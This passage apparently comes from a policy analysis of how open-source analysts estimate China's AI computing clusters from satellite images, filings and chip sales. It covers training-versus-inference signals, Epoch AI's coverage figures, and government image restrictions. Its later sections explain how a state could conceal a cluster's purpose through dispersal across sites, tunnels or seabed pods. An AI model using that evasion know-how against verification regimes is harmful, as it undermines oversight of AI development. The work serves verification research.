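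Smaller sites could easily account for most of the rest. Horinger New Area alone has 62 computing centers, according to The Next Web. By ChinaTalk's count, about 1.64 million H100e inside China had not been located in March. That would fill 164 sites of 10,000 H100e each. At Horinger's efficiency, each site would have around 21 MW of IT power, and sites that size are hard to find in satellite images.

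Some of the chips may not be in use. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract failed chips, and others may be in storage, in transit or waiting for a building to open. The count could also be too high. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single alleged smuggling scheme worth $2.6 billion. But even if no chips had been smuggled, the unlocated share would fall only to 87%.

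Mistakes about the chips at measured sites matter less. If Zhangbei had Huawei's chips instead of H20s, the located total would rise by about 48,000 H100e, a small fraction of the missing compute.

A large secret cluster is also possible, but the supply of chips limits its size. Building one with 500,000 H100e, about a third of Colossus 2, would take all 650,000 Ascend 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count, or more than all the smuggled chips in its median estimate. An owner could combine several kinds of chip, but every chip in the secret cluster would be unavailable to the companies and public computing centers competing for the same supply.

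## Telling AI training from cloud services, inference and empty buildings

After finding and measuring a site, analysts still have to establish whether it is a data center, whether it contains AI chips, how full it is, whether the chips train models or answer requests, and how many organisations use them. The physical evidence gets weaker roughly in that order.

### From industrial building to AI data center

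A large, finished data center is usually easy to tell from other industrial facilities by its combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. This combination is less reliable at small or unfinished sites.

Ordinary servers need the same three things, but AI chips produce much more heat in the same space, so the best physical sign of AI chips is cooling capacity per square metre of floor. Power per square metre is a fair substitute, and the figures given earlier allow a comparison.

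| Building | Power (MW) | Area (m²) | Watts per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khazna's planned site at Ajman | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Average large US cloud site | 39.9 | about 25,000 | 1,600 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, first building | 450 | 111,500 | 4,000 |
| Estimate for 10,000 H100e | 10 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The AI sites have two and a half to five times the density of the others, which is only just enough to tell them apart. If the cooling estimates were wrong by a factor of two, the average cloud site could appear to have 3,200 watts per square metre and Fairwater only 2,000. If they were wrong by a factor of 1.4, Fairwater would still appear denser.

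The amount of cooling per square metre of floor also depends on the number of storeys. A building with 100 MW of cooling and a roof of 25,000 square metres has 4,000 watts per square metre of floor if it has one storey, but 1,000 if it has four. Analysts can estimate a building's height from its shadow.

Calculating power density can also reveal mistakes. Epoch AI's early figure of 1.5 GW for Fairwater implied more than 13,000 watts per square metre, far above anything else in the table.

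High density is good evidence of AI chips, although bitcoin mines and scientific supercomputers can also have it. Low density is weaker evidence that a building has no AI chips, because some AI buildings, such as Amazon's standard halls, have little visible cooling.

### Full, partly empty or idle

The best physical sign of how full a hall is would be the share of its cooling units that are running, observed on many dates. Gaps in a row of cooling units also help, because a hall can't be full until all its cooling is installed.

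These signs distinguish a working hall from an empty one fairly reliably, but they are poor at showing what fraction of the racks contain servers. One reason is that idle chips still use power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems AI causes, puts the idle level at 20–25% of full power. A hall that draws a quarter of its capacity could therefore be full of idle chips or a quarter full of busy ones. If the load stayed that low for months, empty racks would be the more likely explanation, because few owners would leave such expensive chips idle for so long.

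### Training and inference on the same chips

Cooling equipment doesn't show whether a data center is used for training or inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that both consist of basic arithmetic, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* finds that they need comparable amounts of power. The clearest difference is in the network, which is indoors, where satellites can't see it. Large-scale training connects thousands of chips at high speed, while efficient inference needs only dozens to a few hundred in each connected group.

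The best sign visible from outside is probably how the load changes over a day. The review describes training as a fairly steady load from hour to hour, in runs that last from days to months. Inference depends on when people send requests, so a site serving mostly Chinese users should be quieter at four in the morning. Thermal images from day and night might show a difference in the number of warm cooling units. However, cool nights also reduce the need for cooling, and an operator can fill the quiet hours with non-urgent jobs, so this pattern would be weak evidence even if an analyst could get enough images.

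A power meter at the site would identify training much better than satellite imagery or power-plant construction can. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated data, but warns that some inference jobs draw power in a similar rhythm.

Backup power is another weak sign. A training run can restart from a saved copy after an outage, whereas customers notice when inference stops, so an owner who only wanted to train models could save money on generators. Huawei's 230 MW of generators at Horinger could carry most of the load of the first four buildings, which is slight evidence for inference or ordinary cloud services.

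Even if analysts know which chips a site has, they can infer little about how the chips are used. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Some chips sold for inference can also train models. A developer may also choose not to train on chips that can do it. Huawei offers the Ascend 950DT for both training and inference, but TechNode reports that DeepSeek currently has no plans to train on the ones it wants for Inner Mongolia.

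Owners' announcements may not distinguish training from inference either. China Daily's *Hohhot's three intelligent computing centers deploy DeepSeek* (2025) describes a planned computing base at Horinger with a capacity of 60,000 P, which equals about 61,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. Its owner, Paratera, offers it for both training and inference.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because much of the training consists of running the model. *NgramRL* (2026) describes a common method with three stages: the model writes several answers to each problem, a scoring system grades them, and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better answers. The first stage, called rollout, is inference, although its purpose is training.

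Rollout often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) found that rollout took 49% of the average step when training a 32-billion-parameter model, or 58% when the answers contained long chains of reasoning. *BatchGen* (2026) reports 60–80% of training time. These figures come from research systems much smaller than a frontier cluster, so the share at a leading developer could differ. If a developer used, for example, half of its training compute for reinforcement learning and 60% of that for rollout, 30% of its training compute would go to running the model.

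Rollout and model updates can share chips or use separate ones. *CTRL* (2026) runs them on the same GPUs at the same time, because they strain different parts of the hardware. On H100s, the circuits for matrix arithmetic were active 10% of the time during rollout and 56% during updates. Rollout depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H20 has fast memory and slow arithmetic, so it should suit rollout well, and a site like Alibaba's at Zhangbei could contribute more to reinforcement learning than one would expect from its H100e figure.

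Other systems run rollout and updating on separate groups of GPUs, according to *RolloutPipe* (2026). In principle, the groups could be in different buildings or cities. A building used only for rollout would look exactly like an inference site from outside, and even its power use might not reveal the difference. Kimpson and colleagues looked for a cycle that repeats about once a second, but *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a single rollout step for a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15–20 minutes.

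### One user or many

Separate fences, entrances and substations are moderately reliable signs that a campus has several owners, but nothing outside a building shows how many customers rent the chips in it. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Even at Google's well-documented site in Omaha, Epoch AI calls its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

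Contracts and company statements are far better evidence of how many users a data center has than satellite images are. In a country where neither is public, an analyst may have to treat the number as unknown.

### A worked example for a 300 MW campus

Suppose an analyst finds a campus with 300 MW of facility power and wants to know whether it serves one large training effort, meaning that most of its chips are used to train a single developer's models. Rollouts and experiments count as training here. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

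The starting probability should be low, because many campuses of that size provide ordinary cloud services and many AI campuses serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including its inference, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Take 3% as the prior:

Prior odds = 0.03 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.031

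The analyst then finds dense cooling, a dedicated power supply and records showing that one company owns all the chips. The table gives the share of campuses with each clue. The last column gives the share among only those ordinary campuses that have the clues in the rows above.

| Clue | Training campuses | All ordinary campuses | Ordinary campuses with the earlier clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cooling | 100% | 25% | 25% |
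| Dedicated power | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| One chip owner | 90% | 36% | 60% |

If the clues were independent, the likelihood ratios would come from the first two columns of percentages:

Odds = 0.031 × (100 ÷ 25) × (60 ÷ 30) × (90 ÷ 36) = 0.031 × 4 × 2 × 2.5 ≈ 0.62

Probability = 0.62 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 38%

But the clues tend to occur together at ordinary AI campuses. A company that builds a large inference site also needs dense cooling, may want its own power supply to avoid waiting for the grid, and often owns all the chips. Once the analyst has seen the dense cooling, the other two clues add much less:

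Odds = 0.031 × (100 ÷ 25) × (60 ÷ 50) × (90 ÷ 60) = 0.031 × 4 × 1.2 × 1.5 ≈ 0.22

Probability = 0.22 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 18%

Treating the clues as independent would therefore more than double the estimated probability. The correct figure is low mainly because ordinary campuses are so common. Among 1,000 campuses, 16 of the 30 training campuses would have all three clues, but so would 73 of the 970 ordinary ones.

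The result also depends heavily on the prior. With the same clues, a prior of 1% would give a result of 7%, and a prior of 10% would give 44%. An analyst should therefore spend at least as much effort finding out what similar campuses do as examining this one.

Now suppose the analyst obtains a genuine purchase order for a high-speed network connecting all the chips on the campus. Assume that analysts would obtain such an order for 60% of training campuses but only 3% of ordinary campuses with the other three clues, a likelihood ratio of 20:

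Odds = 0.22 × 20 ≈ 4.5

Probability = 4.5 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 82%

This one document changes the odds more than the other three clues combined. It is not proof, because some owners of inference sites might buy such a network to keep the option of training. If 10% of the ordinary campuses had one, the likelihood ratio would be 6 and the probability 57%. The document is so useful because training and inference differ most in their networks, while a sharper image of the chillers would hardly change the result.

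### Capacity and intent

This result may mean that physical evidence shows what a site could do, but not what its owner intends to do with it. A competing interpretation is that intent hardly matters, because an owner could quickly switch a large site to training.

Colossus 1 changed both its user and its main purpose without new construction, and outsiders knew because the companies announced it. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says that Anthropic would take over all of the site's computing capacity within a month and use it to serve subscribers. Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

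Physical evidence still gives some indication of a site's intended use. Storing backups doesn't require hundreds of megawatts of dense cooling, and the three clues in the example raised the probability of a training campus sixfold. The first reading is right to be pessimistic about telling training from inference, but it underestimates how well AI can be told from other computing.

For the second reading, consider how long the 300 MW campus would need for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, typical of a recent frontier model. At a PUE of 1.2 it has 250 MW of IT power, and at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site that provides about 119,000 H100e. Assume that the chips achieve 30% of their theoretical speed:

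Time = 10²⁶ ÷ (119,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 1.4 million seconds ≈ 16 days

If the chips had to use 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed, the run would take about 33 days. A site could therefore spend most of the year on inference and still train a large model. Occasional satellite images would be very unlikely to reveal the switch from inference to training.

The calculation assumes that the chips can work together efficiently, which may be false at a site built for inference. If the site's network connects only small groups of chips, the owner would have to install a better network before using them all for one training run. Mixed hardware is another obstacle, because each step of a synchronised run can finish only when the slowest chip does. Tom's Hardware reports that the mixture of chips at Colossus 1 made it inefficient for training Grok, SpaceXAI's model. That site's change from training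 to inference was also easier than the reverse would be.

Customers can also slow a change in how a site is used. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Musk reserving the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. A company that took back a whole site would disrupt its tenant's service, which outsiders might notice. A government could order tenants out, but a campus with many owners and several kinds of chip would be hard to turn into one cluster.

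These objections apply less to reinforcement learning. An inference site could generate rollouts for a training run elsewhere without upgrading its network, and its owner could divert only some of the chips so that customers would notice little change.

The second reading therefore makes sense for a government that wants to know what a rival could train within a year. That government should count most of the capacity at a site with one owner and uniform chips, and a smaller share at a mixed cloud campus. The result is an upper limit, because developers use many of their chips for other work. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

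Intent matters much more to a government checking whether a rival is obeying a ban on large training runs. A site would have the same capacity whether it ran only permitted inference or broke the ban for 16 days. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that national technical means have limited ability to identify violations that involve only software. Switching a suitably networked site to training would be one such violation.

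## Commercial imagery firms, open-source analysts and government agencies

Much of the public evidence on the size of China's AI clusters comes from one research institute, Epoch AI, which uses images from a few satellite companies. Anyone can check its calculations, but few independent estimates exist to compare them with. A government can also interrupt the supply of images. Intelligence agencies have far more money and better access, but they publish almost none of their findings.

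### From the satellite to a published estimate

Vantor (formerly Maxar), Airbus and Planet Labs operate satellites and sell optical images, while SatVu sells thermal ones. Analysts often buy through a reseller. Epoch AI mostly uses SkyWatch to buy existing images and to order new ones (called "tasking" a satellite).

Satellite imagery prices start at about $15 per square kilometre but can reach several hundred dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. One version of Epoch AI's database covers 96 sites. Photographing each of them four times a year at $500 to $3,000 an image would cost between $190,000 and $1.2 million. These costs may explain why sharp images of Chinese sites are infrequent. Epoch AI lists seven such images of Huawei's Horinger campus between October 2023, when land clearing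 began, and August 2026, or about one every five months.

The analysts differ in how much they publish. Epoch AI lets anyone download and reuse its data with credit, and it links to its calculations for individual sites. The images carry copyright notices from Airbus and other suppliers, so a critic wanting to recount a site's chillers at full resolution might have to buy their own copy. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its data-center model to companies, and outsiders can't inspect it.

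The Federation publishes its own analysis openly and points out that Epoch AI's methodology lacks detail on how to interpret an image. This gap matters because Epoch AI's worst known error, at Fairwater, came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. However, the Federation's study is not an independent check, because its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI.

### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch AI has located

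When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites. By 16 September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. The estimate for 3 December was 46% of deployed capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The calculation is a simple ratio:

Coverage = H100e at sites in the database ÷ H100e deployed worldwide

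At the launch, Epoch AI put the first number at 2.5 million and the second at roughly 15 million. The first is about 17% of the second, which Epoch AI rounded to 15%.

The denominator comes from chip sales, which Epoch AI also has to estimate. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by dividing the companies' revenue by an average price. AMD earned about $5 billion from AI chips in 2024. If all of those chips had been MI300Xs, which cost between $10,000 and $15,000 each, AMD would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 of them. The uncertainty about price alone makes the highest count 1.5 times the lowest.

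For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures, which disagree widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, partly because it suspects that the official figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. That may be right, but Epoch AI's 90% range for Huawei's 2025 chips, 450,000–620,000 H100e, excludes the official figure, which would equal only about 160,000 H100e even if all 200,000 chips had been the more powerful 910C.

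The denominator has also depended on the site estimates. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that two Amazon campuses held 1.3 million of the company's Trainium2 chips. It judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s and put the total at 2.5 million, so a coverage figure based on that total would have been partly circular. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March the institute switched to volumes Amazon had disclosed and cut the total to about 1.4 million. This revision alone raised the two campuses' share of the total from 52% to 93%. Either Amazon had put nearly all its Trainium2s at two sites, or at least one of the estimates was wrong.

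The wide interval is therefore reasonable. If the capacity estimate for known sites were exactly right, an interval of 30–79% would mean that the true world total could be anywhere from 42% below the central estimate to 53% above it.

Even a precise global figure would say little about China, because most of the sites in the database are American. Suppose that China has 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Epoch AI has located 10% of it there and 50% elsewhere:

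Global coverage = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%

If Epoch AI had located 50% of China's capacity too, global coverage would be 50%, well inside the published interval. An analyst who applied the 46% figure to China would therefore be badly overconfident.

Epoch AI is adding Chinese sites. Its public log of changes, *AI data centers updates*, includes Huawei's campus at Wuhu, with 53,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and Envision's Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, with 48,000. Together with Horinger, VNET's campus and Zhangbei, they total 337,000 H100e, about 9% of the 3.6 million that the Institute for Progress estimates are in China.

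### Revisions and incentives

The log is a good reason to trust Epoch AI's openness, but also to check the date of any figure quoted from it, since its estimates for Wuhu changed twice in a week.

| Estimate for Huawei Wuhu | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 November 2026 | 157 | 76,000 |
| 1 November | 199 | 97,000 |
| 6 November | 197 | 53,000 |

The first change recorded new capacity coming into use. The second was a correction: Epoch AI replaced most of the assumed Ascend 910Cs with a mixture of weaker and newer chips, including about 84,000 Nvidia H20s. Its estimate of the site's power fell by 1% and its estimate of computing capacity by 45%. The computing capacity estimate available on 3 November was therefore wrong by Epoch AI's own account three days later, although the power estimate was still about right.

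The log gives the old and new numbers but not the reasons for the changes, so a reader has to look for those in the calculations. On 30 October, Epoch AI also changed the listed owner of the chips at VNET's campus from VNET to ByteDance, with the label "speculative".

Commercial incentives affect the suppliers more obviously than the analysts. SatVu, for example, sells investors a data-center monitoring method that nobody seems to have tested independently. SemiAnalysis's customers will presumably leave if its forecasts are poor, but its secrecy makes errors harder for others to find. Epoch AI is a non-profit, though it also sells research and advice. Its open calculations protect against bias better than its non-profit status does.

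Selection is probably a larger problem than deliberate bias. Epoch AI finds many of its sites through news reports and company announcements, prioritises large ones, and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024. Its typical site is therefore likely to be bigger, newer and better publicised than the typical AI data center. In China, this method favours companies and local governments that publicise their projects, so the database can't show how common unannounced clusters are.

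### One estimate in several outlets

Epoch AI's numbers spread widely because they are free. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) and TechSpot both describe the same map and credit Epoch AI. A writer who cited both articles without naming Epoch AI would appear to have two independent sources.

Suppose an estimate of 300 MW is three times as likely if a site is that large as it is if the site is much smaller. Three independent estimates of 300 MW would multiply the odds in favor of the larger size by 27, but three articles about one estimate would multiply them by only 3.

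News coverage can also change details. TechSpot writes that Meta's Prometheus site "draws roughly 691 megawatts", but Epoch AI estimates capacity, not how much power the site uses. At the 60–80% average load that Epoch AI considers typical, a site with that capacity would draw about 415–550 MW.

Estimates from different analysts can share sources. Epoch AI infers the chips at Huawei's sites from Huawei's sales, and its sales figure for the 910C comes mainly from SemiAnalysis. If Epoch AI's count of 910Cs at those sites seemed consistent with SemiAnalysis' total, that would be partly because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis' figure to produce its count. To check whether two estimates are independent, an analyst has to trace the images, cooling model and chip assumptions behind each.

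### Chinese filings and local announcements

Local documents can provide information that images lack. In June 2026 Building 2 at Horinger looked structurally complete but still had construction equipment around it. A local government then announced that the building had passed a "completion acceptance filing" in about late September. Epoch AI used that notice to project an opening on 22 December, whereas with images alone it would have had to wait until they showed fans turning.

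Reports that Building 6 would hold 100,000 AI chips from Huawei's Ascend 950 series were even more useful, because no image of an unfinished shell could have shown this.

Public tenders can be even better evidence, because a buyer may have to specify the chips and network it wants. A tender shows what the buyer meant to buy and a completion filing shows that a building reached a certain stage, but neither shows that the servers are running. Local governments want to attract investors, so their figures for planned capacity need checking against images, as Khazna's claims did at Ajman.

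If these documents disappeared, forecasts would suffer first. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has a less clear view of a site's future without regulatory documents, especially before construction begins. Estimates for finished buildings would be less precise but would still have some value. Without the reported rack occupancy around Horinger, for example, Epoch AI would have to guess how full Huawei's halls are. Analysts can guard against losing access by saving each document when they find it, but this would not help with sites whose documents were never published.

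### What American intelligence agencies buy

American agencies buy the kind of analysis that could find foreign data centers, but the public record does not show that they use it to look for them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes images for the US government, runs a contract called Luno A, worth up to $290 million over five years. NGA says the contract covers economic, environmental and military activity worldwide.

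In July 2025 NGA (2025) announced a $24.4 million order under Luno A for the satellite company BlackSky to monitor facilities and detect objects such as aircraft, ships and railcars. Vantor (2026) won a $5.3 million contract under a related programme to detect changes to the Earth's surface automatically. An agency might use this kind of detection to notice a newly cleared site that the press had not reported.

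BlackSky monitors more than 14 million square kilometres for the agency, according to Via Satellite (2026). That is about one and a half times the area of China, although the figure is not broken down by country. Photographing the whole area once at $15 per square kilometre would cost $210 million, almost nine times the value of BlackSky's 2025 order. Either the agency pays much less than other customers, or BlackSky looks closely at only a small part of the area.

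The House Intelligence Committee passed its version of the fiscal year 2027 intelligence bill in July 2026, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The committee says the bill would improve agencies' use of open-source intelligence and direct their requirements for commercial satellite data. Its summary of the bill focuses heavily on AI and China but does not mention foreign data centers.

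None of the eleven AI sections in the Senate's version orders agencies to track foreign clusters, according to their descriptions in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The closest section would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed it. A serious analysis would have to consider where the chips were going, so the requirement could create demand for information about data centers.

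The absence of an explicit order is only weak evidence that no tracking takes place, because the bill also has a classified annex, which could contain one. The agencies are unlikely to ignore Chinese AI clusters, given how closely their predecessors watched Soviet uranium plants. But this is an inference from their interests and past behaviour, and no public contract or law confirms it.

The public record contains even less about what classified sensors add. The Senate report gives the total request for national intelligence in 2027, $81.9 billion, but says the committee cannot disclose its budget recommendations because of secrecy. An agency with that much money could easily afford daily images of every known site. Sharper or more frequent images would improve estimates of construction and activity, but they would still not show which chips were inside. Intercepted messages or a human source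 might, so a government with either could know much more than the best open-source analyst, even without better imagery.

### When governments restrict images

The United States has already shown it can cut off commercial images during a conflict. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Planet delayed its images of the Middle East, and on 10 March it extended the delay to two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). On 4 April, Planet said it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March, with case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or in the public interest (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

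Planet told customers in an email, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the Sky Go Dark*, that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do this "voluntarily". Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, but that it was already limiting, on its own, who could order new images of parts of the region or buy old ones. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes the effect on reporters. An analyst tracking the data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, might also have lost access to sharp images.

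A two-week delay would hardly matter for tracking construction, since large clusters take a year or more to build, but an indefinite hold would be much more serious. If a crisis over Taiwan led to a similar request for images of China, the public could lose its sharpest pictures of Chinese clusters just when interest in them was greatest. European operators such as Airbus might not comply, and Sentinel-2 would probably still show land clearing and new roofs, though not cooling units.

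The House bill could make restrictions more common by enforcing limits on the release of sensitive images by satellite companies with US government contracts, such as Vantor and BlackSky. The committee's summary defines "sensitive" only by potential harm to national security. Pictures of American forces seem more likely to be restricted than pictures of Chinese data centers, but companies that depend on government contracts may still be cautious.

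Restrictions can also affect data on the power supply. A 2026 inventory of Chinese wind and solar plants in *Nature* omits some data on the grounds that the plants are critical infrastructure. An analyst trying to match a cluster to a nearby wind farm might have to locate the farm again from images.

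## Concealment, dispersal and deception

A government could try to hide a cluster's existence or disguise its purpose. Hiding the existence of a gigawatt site would be very difficult, because the site has to draw that much power and release it as heat. Disguising its purpose is easier, because outsiders may see a cluster without recognising it if it is divided among ordinary data centers or rented in another country.

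### Why smaller sites go unnoticed

Sites of 10 to 100 MW are visible in satellite images, but few people look for them, and they are less likely than larger ones to make the news, as Epoch AI explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The number of candidates also grows quickly as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses Chinese facilities, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines can also be mistaken for AI data centers, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

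Clymer's classifier succeeded with sites above 10 MW, but this is weak evidence that it would detect sites whose owners disguise them. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, but that those near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Less efficient chips make a cluster harder to hide, because it needs more power for the same computing capacity. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need about 80 MW of IT power at the efficiency of Stargate Abilene, but 210 MW at that of Huawei's Horinger site. Export controls that keep the most efficient chips out of China therefore also make Chinese clusters harder to hide.

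### Training one model at several sites

Small sites can replace a large one for training only if they can work on the same model. The usual method is data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as training several copies of a model at once. Each copy is trained on different data, and the copies then combine their updates.

Companies already train single models across data centers linked by fast connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers and reported that its network was fast enough to keep them synchronised. Lockwood's notes on *Multicluster training* quote Microsoft's Scott Guthrie as saying that the network linking the company's AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits a second.

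Developers can also reduce the traffic between data centers. NVIDIA describes a method that combines the updates within each data center before exchanging them with the others, so the long-distance links carry much less data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method that lets groups of chips drift slightly out of step instead of waiting for each other. The method needs 0.84 gigabits a second across eight data centers, compared with 198 for conventional training, according to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*.

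The method also kept 88% of its training efficiency in a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, while standard methods fell to 27%. This result measures how well training withstands hardware failures, so it doesn't show that distance reduces efficiency by only 12%.

There is less evidence from real training runs with slow connections. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported in March 2025 that an earlier version of DiLoCo had been used to train a model with 10 billion parameters, much smaller than a frontier model, and that training over distance is somewhat less efficient. Google tested the newer method on its Gemma models, which are also smaller than its frontier ones. Multi-site training at the frontier is therefore so far well established only over fast networks.

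China's claims about its national computing network don't show whether its hubs could train a frontier model together. The 20-millisecond limit on delays and Sugon's report of a fully loaded supercomputing network both concern sending jobs to distant computers. A network can do that well and still lack the bandwidth for those computers to share a single training run.

### One gigawatt divided among twenty sites

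A hypothetical Chinese cluster with 1 GW of facility power, a PUE of 1.2 and Horinger's chips has 833 MW of IT power and about 397,000 H100e. In this example, it is split equally among twenty sites, with about 1,000 km of cable between each site and the next.

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, so an update of two bytes per parameter contains 16 terabits. In a common method of combining updates, the data passes around a ring of sites in 38 steps, and each site sends nearly twice the size of the update:

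Data sent by each site = 2 × (19 ÷ 20) × 16 ≈ 30 terabits

If the sites combine their updates every ten seconds, each must send about 3 terabits a second. Google DeepMind's method would cut this to 13 gigabits a second if it achieved the same reduction as in its own comparison. At the 160,000 yuan a month per gigabit quoted earlier for a private line from a western hub, each site's connection would then cost about 2 million yuan a month. A state that owned unused fibre could pay much less.

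Delay matters less because, at 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km of fibre, the 38 steps would add 0.19 seconds to each ten-second cycle, or about 2%.

| | One site | Twenty sites |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power per site | 1,000 MW | 50 MW |
| Computing capacity per site | 397,000 H100e | 20,000 H100e |
| Long-distance bandwidth per site | none | 13–3,000 gigabits a second |
| Time for 10²⁶ calculations | 4.9 days | 6.4 days |
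| Total number of chips | 555,000 | 555,000 |

The times assume that the chips achieve 30% of their theoretical speed and that dispersal makes the run 30% longer. The second assumption adapts a hypothetical penalty from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which argues that a state could easily tolerate it. Even if the penalty were 100%, the run would take only ten days.

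Dispersal does much more to hide the cluster's purpose than its existence. If analysts had a 10% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, the chance that they would miss all twenty is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Analysts looking for a one-gigawatt cluster split into twenty 50 MW sites would probably find at least one site, but on average only two. Those sites would look like ordinary data centers, and nothing about their chillers would link them to the rest. Epoch AI's rule of thumb treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, so if the sites were farther apart than that, even a complete database would list twenty medium-sized data centers instead of one gigawatt cluster.

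Links between the sites, such as a single owner, identical buildings, simultaneous deliveries or unusually large data connections, would be better evidence of a shared purpose. Dispersal also requires more substations and involves more local officials and staff, any of whom could reveal the project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes a similar argument about a secret network of tens of thousands of small nodes, each of which technicians would have to visit. Twenty large sites would be much easier to keep secret than such a network.

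Developers also have reasons other than concealment to use several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10 GW training run is technically feasible at 23 sites beside existing gas plants, linked by 4,800 km of fibre. This would solve a power shortage, but the sites would not be hard to see because they would average 435 MW each.

### Tunnels and the heat they release

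Tencent openly operates an underground data center in hillside tunnels in Guizhou. Rock hides the halls of such a site from satellites, but it can't absorb their heat for long. A 100 MW site releases enough heat in a year to warm about 70 million cubic metres of rock by 20°C, but heat spreads only 5 to 10 metres through rock in that time. Air or water therefore has to carry the heat outside.

If air left the tunnels 10°C warmer than it entered, removing 100 MW would take about 8,300 cubic metres a second:

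Area of the exhaust openings = 8,300 m³/s ÷ 10 m/s = 830 m²

That equals ten openings, each 9 metres by 9 metres, and the tunnels would need similar intakes. Cooling with water would take only about 2.4 tonnes a second for the same temperature rise, but the water would have to carry the heat to a cooling tower, river, lake or sea.

Generating the power underground would make the heat problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a state might secretly supply hundreds of megawatts, because naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts each. But a reactor typically turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so one powering a 100 MW data center would produce about 300 MW of heat, all of which would have to leave the site.

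Excavating an underground data center would also leave traces. If 10 MW of servers need 2,000 square metres, digging a 100 MW hall six metres high would produce about 300,000 tonnes of rock, or 10,000 truckloads of 30 tonnes. Analysts would probably notice that much digging, but it would look like work on a mine or a road tunnel. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not reveal that it is for a data center.

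### Data centers on the seabed

China has commercial data centers underwater. The company Highlander placed its first commercial module off Hainan in 2023 and added a second, with about 400 servers, in February 2025. A partly submerged site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, with 24 MW planned. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports these figures and examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed.

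They estimate that such a cluster would need 150–200 MW and 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each. The sea would cool it easily, and how much the water warmed would depend on how quickly it moved:

Warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

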